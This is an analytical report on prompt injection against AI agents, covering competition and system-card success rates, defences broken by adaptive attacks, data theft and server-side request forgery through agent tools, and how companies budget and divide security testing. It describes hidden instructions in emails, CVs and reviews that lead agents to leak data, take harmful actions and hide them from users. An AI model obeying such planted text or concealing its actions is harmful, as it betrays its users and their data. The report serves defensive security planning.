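The forecast that model manipulation will dominate depends on how often an injection succeeds and how much damage a success can do. Researchers can measure success in simulated products without waiting for criminals to attack real ones. The harm to expect is roughly:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × damage per success

A company that uses another company's model has little control over how easily attacks on the model succeed, but by choosing the agent's tools and permissions, it largely determines how much damage they can do. If a new model cuts the success rate of attacks from 5% to 1%, and the company responds by letting the agent handle payments ten times as large, the expected harm from the same number of attempts doubles.

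### How an injection becomes a theft

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs three things in the same product: private data the agent can read, untrusted content the attacker can write and the agent will read, and a way to send information out. In EchoLeak, these were Copilot's access to internal files, the attacker's email, and images that the browser loaded automatically. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails, even if the attacker can easily manipulate the model.

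The company behind the recruiting assistant could remove each one, but an injection could still do some harm.

| What the company removes | How | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant can open only the application it is working on | Change how the assistant describes that candidate |
| Untrusted content | A separate model without tools reads each CV and returns only set fields, such as years of experience | Put false values in those fields |
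| A way out | The assistant sends only fixed email templates, and the chat window loads no outside images | Mislead the recruiter about a candidate |

Restricting the assistant's emails to job applicants would not be enough, because the attacker may be one of them. The company also has to restrict what each email can contain.

An attacker needs all three only to steal data. An injection can make an agent delete records or approve a payment even if the agent has no access to private data and no way to send anything out.

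### Two public competitions

Gray Swan AI, a security firm, runs competitions in which members of the public attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly.

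Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. These results support the forecast, since autonomous agents read a lot of outside content. However, some of the violations, such as producing copyrighted text, would hardly count as security findings in a product test.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a later Gray Swan competition that used only indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code repository. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it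 in its final reply.

Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called business tools were the easiest to manipulate, at 4.8%, followed by agents operating a computer screen at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%. A user who read only the agent's reply would have missed most of the successful attacks, which makes it more plausible that real attacks go unseen.

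Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could read the conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which action to trigger. A criminal would usually have to guess both. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning in most of the models, which may have made some of them easier to attack.

### Whether attacks succeed less often

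Attacks succeeded in 3.4% of attempts in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. This doesn't show that success rates fell, because the rules differed too much for a fair comparison. The first competition included direct attacks, while the second usually required concealment.

A better test is to try the same attacks on an older and a newer model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the difference arises because the set included some attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

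Developers also publish results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) presents Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In tests of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

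Coding agents also became more resistant to attack. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June card, reports that adaptive attacks, which the attacker changes in response to the defence, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

Comparing figures from different cards is riskier. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, no attacks succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat. The attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the June card is higher, even though the model is newer. The most likely reason is that Anthropic made the test harder.

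Researchers can also read the same system card in different ways. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that a reassuring headline obscured this. Both can be right, because Anthropic also places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests.

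These models are no longer the newest. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a card that Anthropic published in November. But the results up to July suggest that a single attempt now succeeds less often against the best models, at least on the tests that developers choose to publish. A company that runs its product on a cheaper or older model can't assume the same improvement.

### What repeated attempts add

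If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In practice, the chance rises more slowly than this formula predicts. The formula gives an alarmingly high chance over many attempts even when p is small.

In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on. VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

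The second competition has the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in 13 (35%). Some of the gap may be due to participants spreading their attempts unevenly. The rest of the gap suggests that a model can be weak in some situations and much stronger in others, so an average rate is a poor guide to any one product.

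Persistence still helps attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts against every model, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Attackers can succeed even faster by reusing attacks that have already worked. The organisers of the 2025 competition selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Trying one attack per scenario led models to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attacks most models broke them in nearly all scenarios.

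Rate limits slow down a direct attacker more than an indirect one. An indirect attacker can practise on their own account with the same product, then send the victim only the version of the attack that works.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers can add defences around a model, and many do very well in published tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

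| Type of defence | Example | Earlier or fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, which marks some text so that the model can tell trusted text from outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | PIGuard | not given | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON, which runs the model a second time on a different task | not given | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

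Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could break each defence, not how much work it took, so these rates don't give the chance that one attempt will succeed. A version of Meta SecAlign was also in the second Gray Swan competition, where attacks succeeded in no more than 8.5% of attempts against any model. The same defence can therefore stop most individual attempts and still fail against someone who keeps refining the attack.

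On a selected set of scenarios and defences, human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. More than 500 people took part in the competition, so a company shouldn't expect the same result from one tester working for a week. Nasr and colleagues still recommend using detectors as one layer of defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

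In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences by hiding three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and having an automated attacker try to extract them, learning from each reply. Every defence that relied on the model failed, the weakest after about 390 attacks and the strongest after about 2,770. A filter in ordinary code, which blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

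That result is less impressive than it looks, because Deep and colleagues counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared word for word in the reply, which is almost exactly what the filter blocks. A reply that spelled the secret backwards would pass the filter and also count as safe. The chatbot they tested had no tools to misuse. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells products for checking such defences. Their advice to keep secrets out of prompts doesn't depend on the filter's score, since a model can't reveal a password it never receives.

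### Attacks that join the two weaknesses

Some experiments test whether an attacker can reach an ordinary software flaw through the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a small ticket website called TicketOracle. Its assistant answers questions about concerts using one tool, which fetches whatever web address the model supplies. The same machine runs an administration service that lists and deletes users. Outsiders can't connect to that service, but the assistant's tool can, which exposes the site to server-side request forgery through the model.

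Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried four direct attacks on seven models, ten times each. The first column of figures gives results for the site with no restriction on addresses. The last column gives results for tests in which the standing instructions told the model which addresses it could fetch and the attacker hid an instruction in a concert review.

| Model | Direct attacks, no restriction (out of 40) | Hidden instruction, restriction in the prompt (out of 10) |
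|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

The website had the same flaw in every test, but its exploitability ranged from certain to apparently nil depending on the model. A company could therefore make an old flaw exploitable by switching to a cheaper model, without changing its own code. The two models with clean records may still be vulnerable, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian didn't refine their prompts against them, and Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks can make a weak defence look strong.

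The restriction in the prompt stopped all the direct attacks on every model. But with Llama, the planted review attack succeeded 6 times out of 10 without the restriction and 10 out of 10 with it. This doesn't prove that the restriction made Llama more vulnerable, because the review used against the restricted version contained extra text designed to get around the restriction.

The planted review also shows the difference between exposing data and stealing it. When an innocent customer asked about a concert, the assistant read the review, fetched the administrators' details and included them in its answer. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian counted this as a successful attack, but the data went to the customer, not the attacker. To steal it, the attacker would also have needed a way to get the data out, which a tool that fetches any address could provide.

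The recommended repair is an ordinary software fix. The model should supply only a concert's identifier, and the application should check it and build the address itself. This would block all five attacks for all seven models and for any model the company adopts later. A penetration tester could confirm the repair by giving the tool forbidden addresses directly.

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the way a model connects to its tools affects its exposure to attack. It compares function calling, in which the agent's own program holds the tool definitions and runs the tools, with MCP, in which separate servers run them. Across 3,250 test scenarios and seven models, attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with function calling and 62.59% with MCP.

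MCP was more resistant to attacks on the software, such as tampering with the values passed to a tool, but less resistant to attacks on the model. A team that chose MCP for its lower total could therefore end up more exposed to prompt injection. Some of the tests also assume that the attacker can intercept traffic between the agent and its tools or add a tool, either of which would already be a serious breach.

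The highest success rates, 91% to 96%, came from attacks that chained several steps across the system. These rates are hard to reconcile with Gasmi and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the chances of success at each step. A four-step chain would need a success rate of nearly 98% at each step to reach 91% overall. Since the average attack succeeded far less often, the chained tests must have used unusually easy steps or a looser definition of success. They are poor evidence that combining attacks makes them more likely to work. The stronger reason to test combinations is that an injection may be the only way to reach a flaw such as TicketOracle's.

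### One attack counted thousands of times

Automated tools can generate working injections far faster than people. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers train an agent to resist the attacks that such tools collect.

Researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, about 19 for each task where it succeeded. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attack methods. The most effective method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

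The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons across two models and two training methods. There were only 40 test tasks, so the rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. In the other three comparisons, the difference was one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that He and colleagues chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected model. The experiment is reasonable evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but not that they usually make it worse.

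He and colleagues think the tools found a few tricks and kept rewording them. One trick is to tell the agent that it has already finished the user's task. To check, they used a language model to describe how each attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into techniques. They scored how well those techniques explained attacks from another source, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.2. Their own tool, which is rewarded for finding new techniques, reached about 0.6. The comparison somewhat favours their tool because its reward uses the same kind of score.

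People also reuse attacks. In the second Gray Swan competition, one participant supplied 63 of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues later analysed, all from nearly the same template. Together, they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A model developer may have one weakness to train away, while the companies running the agents could have as many as 21 harmful actions to prevent.

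A product company should therefore count findings by what its developers have to change. For example, an automated tool might give the recruiting company 1,000 working prompts, of which 980 make the assistant email data to a stranger and 20 make it search another employer's records. The report should then contain two findings, one about what the email tool can send and one about the search account's permissions. Listing all 1,000 would make prompt injection look hundreds of times more common than a broken access check that a tester reported once. The number of working prompts is still a useful sign of how easily an attacker could exploit each finding.

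### Limiting the damage by design

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's argument that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. The Decoder notes that OpenAI made a similar admission the same month. If they are right, developers should design the rest of the system assuming that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

The experiments since then are consistent with this argument, but they can't prove that "never" is right. The 2.0% rate against Opus 5 is a real improvement, but attackers still sometimes succeed after only 15 attempts. SuperAlign summarises the centre's warning as applying to current architectures. A model with separate channels for instructions and data could overturn that warning if the separation held against skilled attackers who knew the design.

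People who would test conventional flaws first can accept nearly all of these results. They argue that if nobody can guarantee a model will resist injection, the dependable protection is to make a successful injection harmless. They would do this with least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task requires, and isolation, which separates components so that an attacker who controls one can't reach the others. Engineers have used both for decades, and testers can check them without writing a prompt.

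The adaptive attacks aren't evidence against limiting what an agent is allowed to do, because all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke try instead to make the model resist attacks or to detect them. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training isn't enough, and they recommend designs that restrict agents' capabilities and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. TicketOracle's repair is a small example of such a design.

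The same competition shows a limit to this reply, because its organisers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, an assistant that sorts email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses it. In another, a coding agent adds a backdoor to the program it was asked to fix. Neither agent needs excessive permissions to do this harm, because an email assistant has to be able to mark messages as read and a coding agent has to be able to change code.

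Isolation has a similar gap. If a model without tools reads each CV and passes on only predefined fields, text hidden in a CV can't make the assistant send email, but it can still change two years of experience to twelve. Asking a person to approve each action helps only if that person can recognise a bad one, and a recruiter may have no reason to doubt the twelve years.

Least privilege also makes the recruiting assistant less convenient for customers, who pay for it partly because it can search, rank and send email without supervision. The company will therefore probably keep a few powers that an attacker could abuse. Testers do need to write attack prompts for those powers, because the model's resistance is the main thing preventing harm, and they need to repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model.

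## How testing teams and budgets are divided

Reviewing an agent's permissions and writing attack prompts take different skills, so companies may give the two jobs to different teams and pay for them from different budgets. Several surveys from late 2025 and 2026 cover spending on AI security, but they don't reliably measure how testers divide their time between conventional flaws and attacks on the model. They are more useful on who is responsible for the work and who pays for it.

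### Budgets and responsibility

The most detailed figures come from Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026*. Pentera, which sells automated security testing, hired the research firm Global Surveyz to survey 300 senior IT and security executives in December 2025. All worked for US companies with at least 3,000 employees, so their answers may not apply to a start-up with one product.

Only 1% of the companies surveyed had a budget specifically for the cybersecurity of their AI attack surface. Another 78% paid for AI security from a broader budget category, such as cloud or application security, and 21% expected to add a separate budget line within a year. The companies spent an average of about $300,000 a year on penetration testing of all kinds. Many may not know how much of that went to testing AI products, let alone how much paid for prompt injection attempts.

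The reported share of companies that test AI products depends on how the question is worded. When Pentera asked executives where they direct their penetration testers, 52% included the "AI ecosystem", compared with 77% for the most common target. When it asked which AI-related scenarios they cover in red teaming or other offensive testing, only 4% had not added any, but the list included attacks that don't touch an AI product. The most common, at 72%, was phishing and impersonation with AI-generated material, which tests whether employees can spot a fake.

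Prompt injection was on the same list, and 68% said they test for it. That is hard to reconcile with the 52%, unless many companies try prompt injection outside their penetration tests or some executives answered imprecisely. The same share, 68%, said they test AI services for excessive or misconfigured permissions, which are mostly conventional flaws. This doesn't mean companies spend equal time on each, because a company that spent a month on permissions and an hour on prompts would have chosen both answers.

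Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers in ten countries for Kroll in November and December 2025. On average, their organisations spent 13% of their AI budgets "on using AI to test security controls or to test the models themselves". The figure therefore includes spending on AI tools that test ordinary systems, such as an office network. It is also a share of AI spending, so it isn't comparable with Pentera's 12%, which is the share of security spending that companies devote to penetration tests.

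Other surveys suggest that companies want to do more about AI than their budgets allow. ETR (2026) surveyed 517 technology leaders and reported that protecting language models and generative AI had overtaken cloud security as their top security budget priority. However, there may not be much new money for this planned spending. Respondents to ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) reported an average budget increase of 5%, and 58% said their budgets were too small to deal with AI-related risks. BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders and found that over 80% were still increasing budgets into 2027, but the money also has to cover new AI security tools and defences against attackers who use AI.

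Responsibility for AI security, like its funding, is often divided. In Pentera's survey, 56% of executives said that several teams share responsibility for securing their AI systems. Another 20% named the security team, 16% the IT or infrastructure team, 6% an outside provider and 2% the application or research team.

### Separate teams, combined teams and outside firms

Microsoft has a separate AI red team, but it has never worked only on models. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it grew out of the company's existing red teams. At first it looked mainly for traditional vulnerabilities and tried evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a model misclassifies it. In 2021 it still worked mainly on application security. It did more testing for harmful content as Microsoft released generative products, and agents later added more ways to attack a system.

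A permanent specialist team can apply what it learns from one product to the next. It can also build tools that no single product team would have time to make, such as PyRIT, Microsoft's free framework for automating attacks on generative AI. But Microsoft's team completed just over 80 operations from 2021 to October 2024, so most changes to most products must have gone out without its involvement. It also only identifies risks, which the product teams then have to fix. A company with one AI product would have little use for such a team, except perhaps around a major release.

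A small company can instead have its application security testers learn to attack models. Bozdemir says their existing expertise is directly transferable, and supports this by pairing each of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications with an older one. For instance, excessive agency corresponds to privilege escalation, and improper output handling to cross-site scripting.

NVISO argues that traditional security testing suits AI poorly because it assumes each input has one correct output. A tester can check that a $100 order gets a $10 discount, but a summary of meeting notes has no single correct wording. Testers must instead decide what the system should never do and check whether it stays within those limits. For the recruiting assistant, one limit might be that it never emails one employer's candidates to another employer.

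Bozdemir and NVISO disagree less than these positions suggest. NVISO accepts that older methods work on the code around the model, and Bozdemir says that testers must adapt what they know. An application tester can already judge whether the assistant's search account has too many permissions. The tester still has to learn how to write persuasive injections, vary them when they fail and estimate a success rate from repeated attempts. The advantage of a combined team is that the person who makes an injection work can immediately trace it into the tool's code.

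An outside firm can supply skills that a company lacks, and a firm that does both kinds of testing can also connect the findings if the contract calls for it. A company that buys a web test in March and an AI red team exercise in September may get two separate reports, even from the same firm. The buyer should include the tools' code and permissions in the scope of the AI test and ask the firm to record the hours it spends on each kind of attack. After a few tests, those records would give the company a better basis for dividing its time than any of the surveys.

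In November 2026 OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which its own staff and researchers from the security firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to test its defences. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company also has what it calls a Defense Factory, where engineers use models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If models take over much of the search for conventional flaws, people will have more time for work that is harder to automate. Some of that may also be conventional security work, such as deciding which permissions an agent should have.

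### What bug bounties accept and pay

Companies rarely publish their internal testing budgets, but bug bounty rules show which attacks they will pay outsiders to find. OpenAI runs two public programmes, one of which is a security bounty for conventional flaws. Pogorelec reports that it pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. An exceptional flaw can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

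In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate safety bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information, as long as the attack works at least half the time. The highest reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

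The 50% rule helps ensure that OpenAI's engineers can reproduce the attacks they receive, but it excludes some dangerous ones. An injection that works 5% of the time would not qualify, although a criminal who got it in front of 1,000 users' agents could expect about 50 successes. Researchers looking for a reward have little reason to report such an attack, so companies can't rely on a bounty programme to find it.

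Google judges AI bug reports mainly by what the attack does to a victim. *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of attacks that qualify, and both are prompt injections. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection makes a model summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* is therefore too broad when it says that prompt injection is out of scope. The exclusion seems to apply to injections that change only what the model says.

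Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in infrastructure and code. The rules published in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and they don't mention prompt injection by name. Anthropic does accept reports of some flaws at the point where the model's output becomes an action, including ways to bypass the permission request that its coding agent, Claude Code, shows before running a command.

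| Company | Top reward for a conventional flaw | Top reward for a model-level attack on another user | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 | Separate private campaigns, up to $25,000 |
| Google | $151,515 in the main programme, $250,000 for Chrome, $300,000 for mobile apps | $20,000 before any bonus | No reward; users report them inside the product |
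| Anthropic | not given | not given | Separate campaign in 2025, up to $25,000 |

The figures for Google's conventional flaws are its 2024 rewards (Google, 2025). Both companies with published figures offer much higher maximum rewards for conventional flaws, but OpenAI's 13-fold difference doesn't mean it considers them 13 times as harmful. The worst conventional flaws can expose every customer at once, while an injection usually has to reach each victim's agent separately. An exceptional conventional flaw may also take months to find, and companies have to pay enough to make that work worthwhile.

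Rewards also depend on how many people can find a given kind of flaw. SecurityWeek reported that Google cut many of its Chrome rewards in 2026, while AI tools were producing a surge of vulnerability reports across the industry. Google kept the $250,000 reward for a complete chain of exploits that takes over the browser. If AI tools make a type of bug easier to find, the reward for it can fall even if the bug is just as harmful. A company that divided its testing time according to bounties would therefore be basing the division partly on how scarce reports of each flaw are.

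Total payouts also favour conventional flaws. Google paid $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. Its AI programme paid $890,000 of that, or about 5%, compared with $3.7 million for Chrome and $3.5 million for cloud services. That 5% doesn't measure payouts for attacks on models, because the AI programme also pays for conventional problems, such as turning on a server feature without authorisation, and the Chrome programme has its own category for flaws in Chrome's AI features.

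Google paid less per report at its invitation-only AI hacking event than at its cloud event. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the AI event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 per report. The cloud event in Sunnyvale produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report. The researchers and rules differed, but this gap is much smaller than the gap between the maximum rewards.

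### Why jailbreaks go elsewhere

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it sent reports about model safety to a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Blocking one wording of a jailbreak, for example, may leave many others that work. Google likewise considers a vulnerability programme the wrong format for content problems and asks users to report them inside the product, with details of the model and context.

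An indirect injection also has a different victim from a typical jailbreak, because the attacker uses someone else's agent against its owner. A user who jailbreaks a model usually manipulates it in their own session, and any harm comes from what they do with the answer. If the answer is already easy to find, the jailbreak adds little. Google (2023) excluded reports of this kind from its first rules for AI products, and OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily searchable information.

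Companies pay for jailbreaks when they can define success narrowly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made the model answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics on an unreleased system. Both rewards are more than three times the maximum in OpenAI's safety bounty, which suggests that the companies consider some jailbreaks important despite the separation.

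A product company can use the same distinction to plan its tests. The people who handle content and reputation should deal with offensive answers from the recruiting assistant, while the security team should deal with cases where someone else's text makes it send a candidate's data to a stranger. If the company combines the two under "AI testing", the security team could spend several days on offensive answers.

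### What pushes time towards each kind of test

Checklists make tests easier to sell and compare, but they can determine how testers divide their time. Suppose a tester has ten days and gives one to each entry on OWASP's list for LLM applications. Prompt injection and misinformation get one day each, even if the product's most dangerous feature is a tool that sends email. A login session that never expires has no entry of its own, so the tester may not look for it. Bozdemir's table of older equivalents could help a team notice the conventional side of each AI risk, but it leaves out conventional flaws that OWASP's list doesn't cover.

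European law gives some companies a reason to test models specifically. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, and NVISO notes that this includes poisoned data and adversarial inputs as well as ordinary cybersecurity. Employment is a high-risk area, so a recruiting assistant that ranks candidates would probably fall under these rules if sold in the EU. A clean web penetration test would not be enough evidence of compliance, because it wouldn't show how the assistant handles a manipulated CV. Article 15 doesn't set a number of testing days, though, and a company could meet much of the duty by limiting what a successful attack can do.

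The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to run adversarial tests on the models themselves. Those tests don't cover the tools and permissions that another company adds when it rents a model.

Insurers also press some companies to test. In Pentera's survey, 44% of executives said their cyber insurer requires proof of penetration testing of their AI systems, while 52% said it doesn't. Customers could have a similar effect by asking in security questionnaires whether the company has tested for prompt injection. Such requirements can get a neglected test into the budget, but a company can satisfy a yes-or-no question by spending an hour trying copied prompts. Asking what the assistant can do after a successful injection would lead to a more useful test.

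Vendors have their own reasons to encourage more testing. Pentera recommends testing more often and reports that 80% of companies with quarterly penetration tests were at least somewhat confident in their AI security, compared with 71% of those with annual tests. But confident companies aren't necessarily secure, and the more confident ones may have larger budgets. Bozdemir's article ends with an invitation to download HackerOne's checklist for matching tests to a company's "maturity". The vendors' advice may still be good, but it doesn't help a buyer decide which existing test to cut.

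Teams often shift time back to conventional testing because they lack skilled people. When asked for their two biggest barriers to securing AI, 50% of Pentera's respondents chose a lack of internal expertise, 30% chose unclear testing methods, and only 17% chose a limited budget. Most are spending more because of AI, but 64% expect to increase their budgets without adding staff. A team that knows web applications will tend to find web flaws, so its reports will make web flaws look like the main problem. Hiring a specialist in prompt injection can make prompt injection look like the main problem instead.

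### The gap between the model and its tools

Dividing the work between two teams can leave nobody responsible for the point where the model's output triggers an action. Suppose the recruiting company hires a web security team and an AI red team for five days each. The web team confirms that only a logged-in recruiter can use the email tool. It sees no problem with the tool accepting any address, because recruiters routinely email new people.

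The AI team hides an instruction in a CV that makes the assistant email a candidate's data to a stranger. The team reports this as a prompt injection, and the company accepts the risk because it can't retrain a model it rents. The web team had assumed that the AI team would check what the model could do with the email tool, while the AI team had assumed that the web team had approved the tool's limits. Neither team asked whether the tool should send email to any address the model supplies.

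After ten days of paid testing, the company still has its most important flaw. That flaw may also have the wrong severity rating because each team saw only half of the attack, as could easily have happened with BodySnatcher.

Aikido's *State of AI Security Development 2026* (2026), a survey of software teams, provides some indirect evidence that such divisions matter. Teams with separate tools for application and cloud security were 50% more likely to face incidents. Aikido sells a product that combines the two kinds of tools, and the result is only a correlation. Larger companies may have both more separate tools and more incidents. The survey also compares tools rather than testing teams, so it doesn't show that merging teams would prevent incidents.

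Bounty rules can leave a similar gap. When a user lets Claude Code accept its own edits automatically, it can change files that other software on the machine later runs. Anthropic treats this as the user's responsibility, not a vulnerability in Claude Code. That may be a reasonable limit for Anthropic's programme, but it gives outside researchers no financial reason to investigate this kind of attack. A company whose developers use that setting has to check for itself which files the agent can change and which programs run them.

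Companies can close the gap without merging their teams if one named person is responsible for every tool the model can use. For each tool, that person should know which account it runs under, which values it accepts and who tested them. The AI team can then give the web team the exact tool calls its prompt injections produced, and the web team can repeat those calls with other values and with the model switched off. The web team can also tell the AI team which harmful calls the code still allows, so the AI team doesn't waste time on prompts for actions the code will block.

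OpenAI divides outside reports between a security bounty and a safety bounty. Researchers should use the security bounty if they get past a user's permissions and the safety bounty if they hijack an agent with hidden text. Many attacks could fit either description, so the two teams can pass reports to each other instead of rejecting those sent to the wrong program.

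## Calculating a split

A company can use its own estimates to calculate how to divide its tester-days, which surveys and bounty rules don't specify. For each kind of attack, it has to estimate the expected loss, the share of findings its developers will fix, and how quickly testers find the flaws. The worked examples below use invented dollar amounts.

### How much to spend in total

Economists have studied the size of a security budget more than its division. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that protects one set of information, such as a customer list. The company estimates the loss from a breach, the probability that someone attacks, and the vulnerability v, which is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. L is the loss multiplied by the probability of an attack, so the expected loss without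 further spending is vL.

The model also needs a function that gives the probability of a successful attack after the company spends z dollars. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers this probability, but by less than the dollar before. The company should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

One family of functions gives an attacker's chance of success as v/(αz + 1)^β, where z is the amount spent on security, v is the chance of success with no spending, and α and β describe how productive the spending is. Suppose β is 1, α is 0.00001, v is 50%, and the potential loss L is $400,000. The expected loss with no spending is $200,000, and the best investment is about $41,400, or 21% of that. That investment lowers the attacker's chance of success from 50% to about 35%.

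Gordon and Loeb proved that for this family and a second one, v^(αz + 1), the best investment is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the second family, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same α and L, the company should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. Prompt injection may be similar for a company that rents its model, since trying to make the model more resistant could cost a lot and achieve little.

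The 37% limit doesn't hold for every function. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson starts with a function in which enough spending removes the threat completely, then adjusts it to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. The best investment can then come close to 50% of the expected loss. Without the condition on how smoothly the function must curve, the best investment can come close to 100%. Mathematicians have extended the 37% result to many other functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), but a company would still need to know which function describes its own defences.

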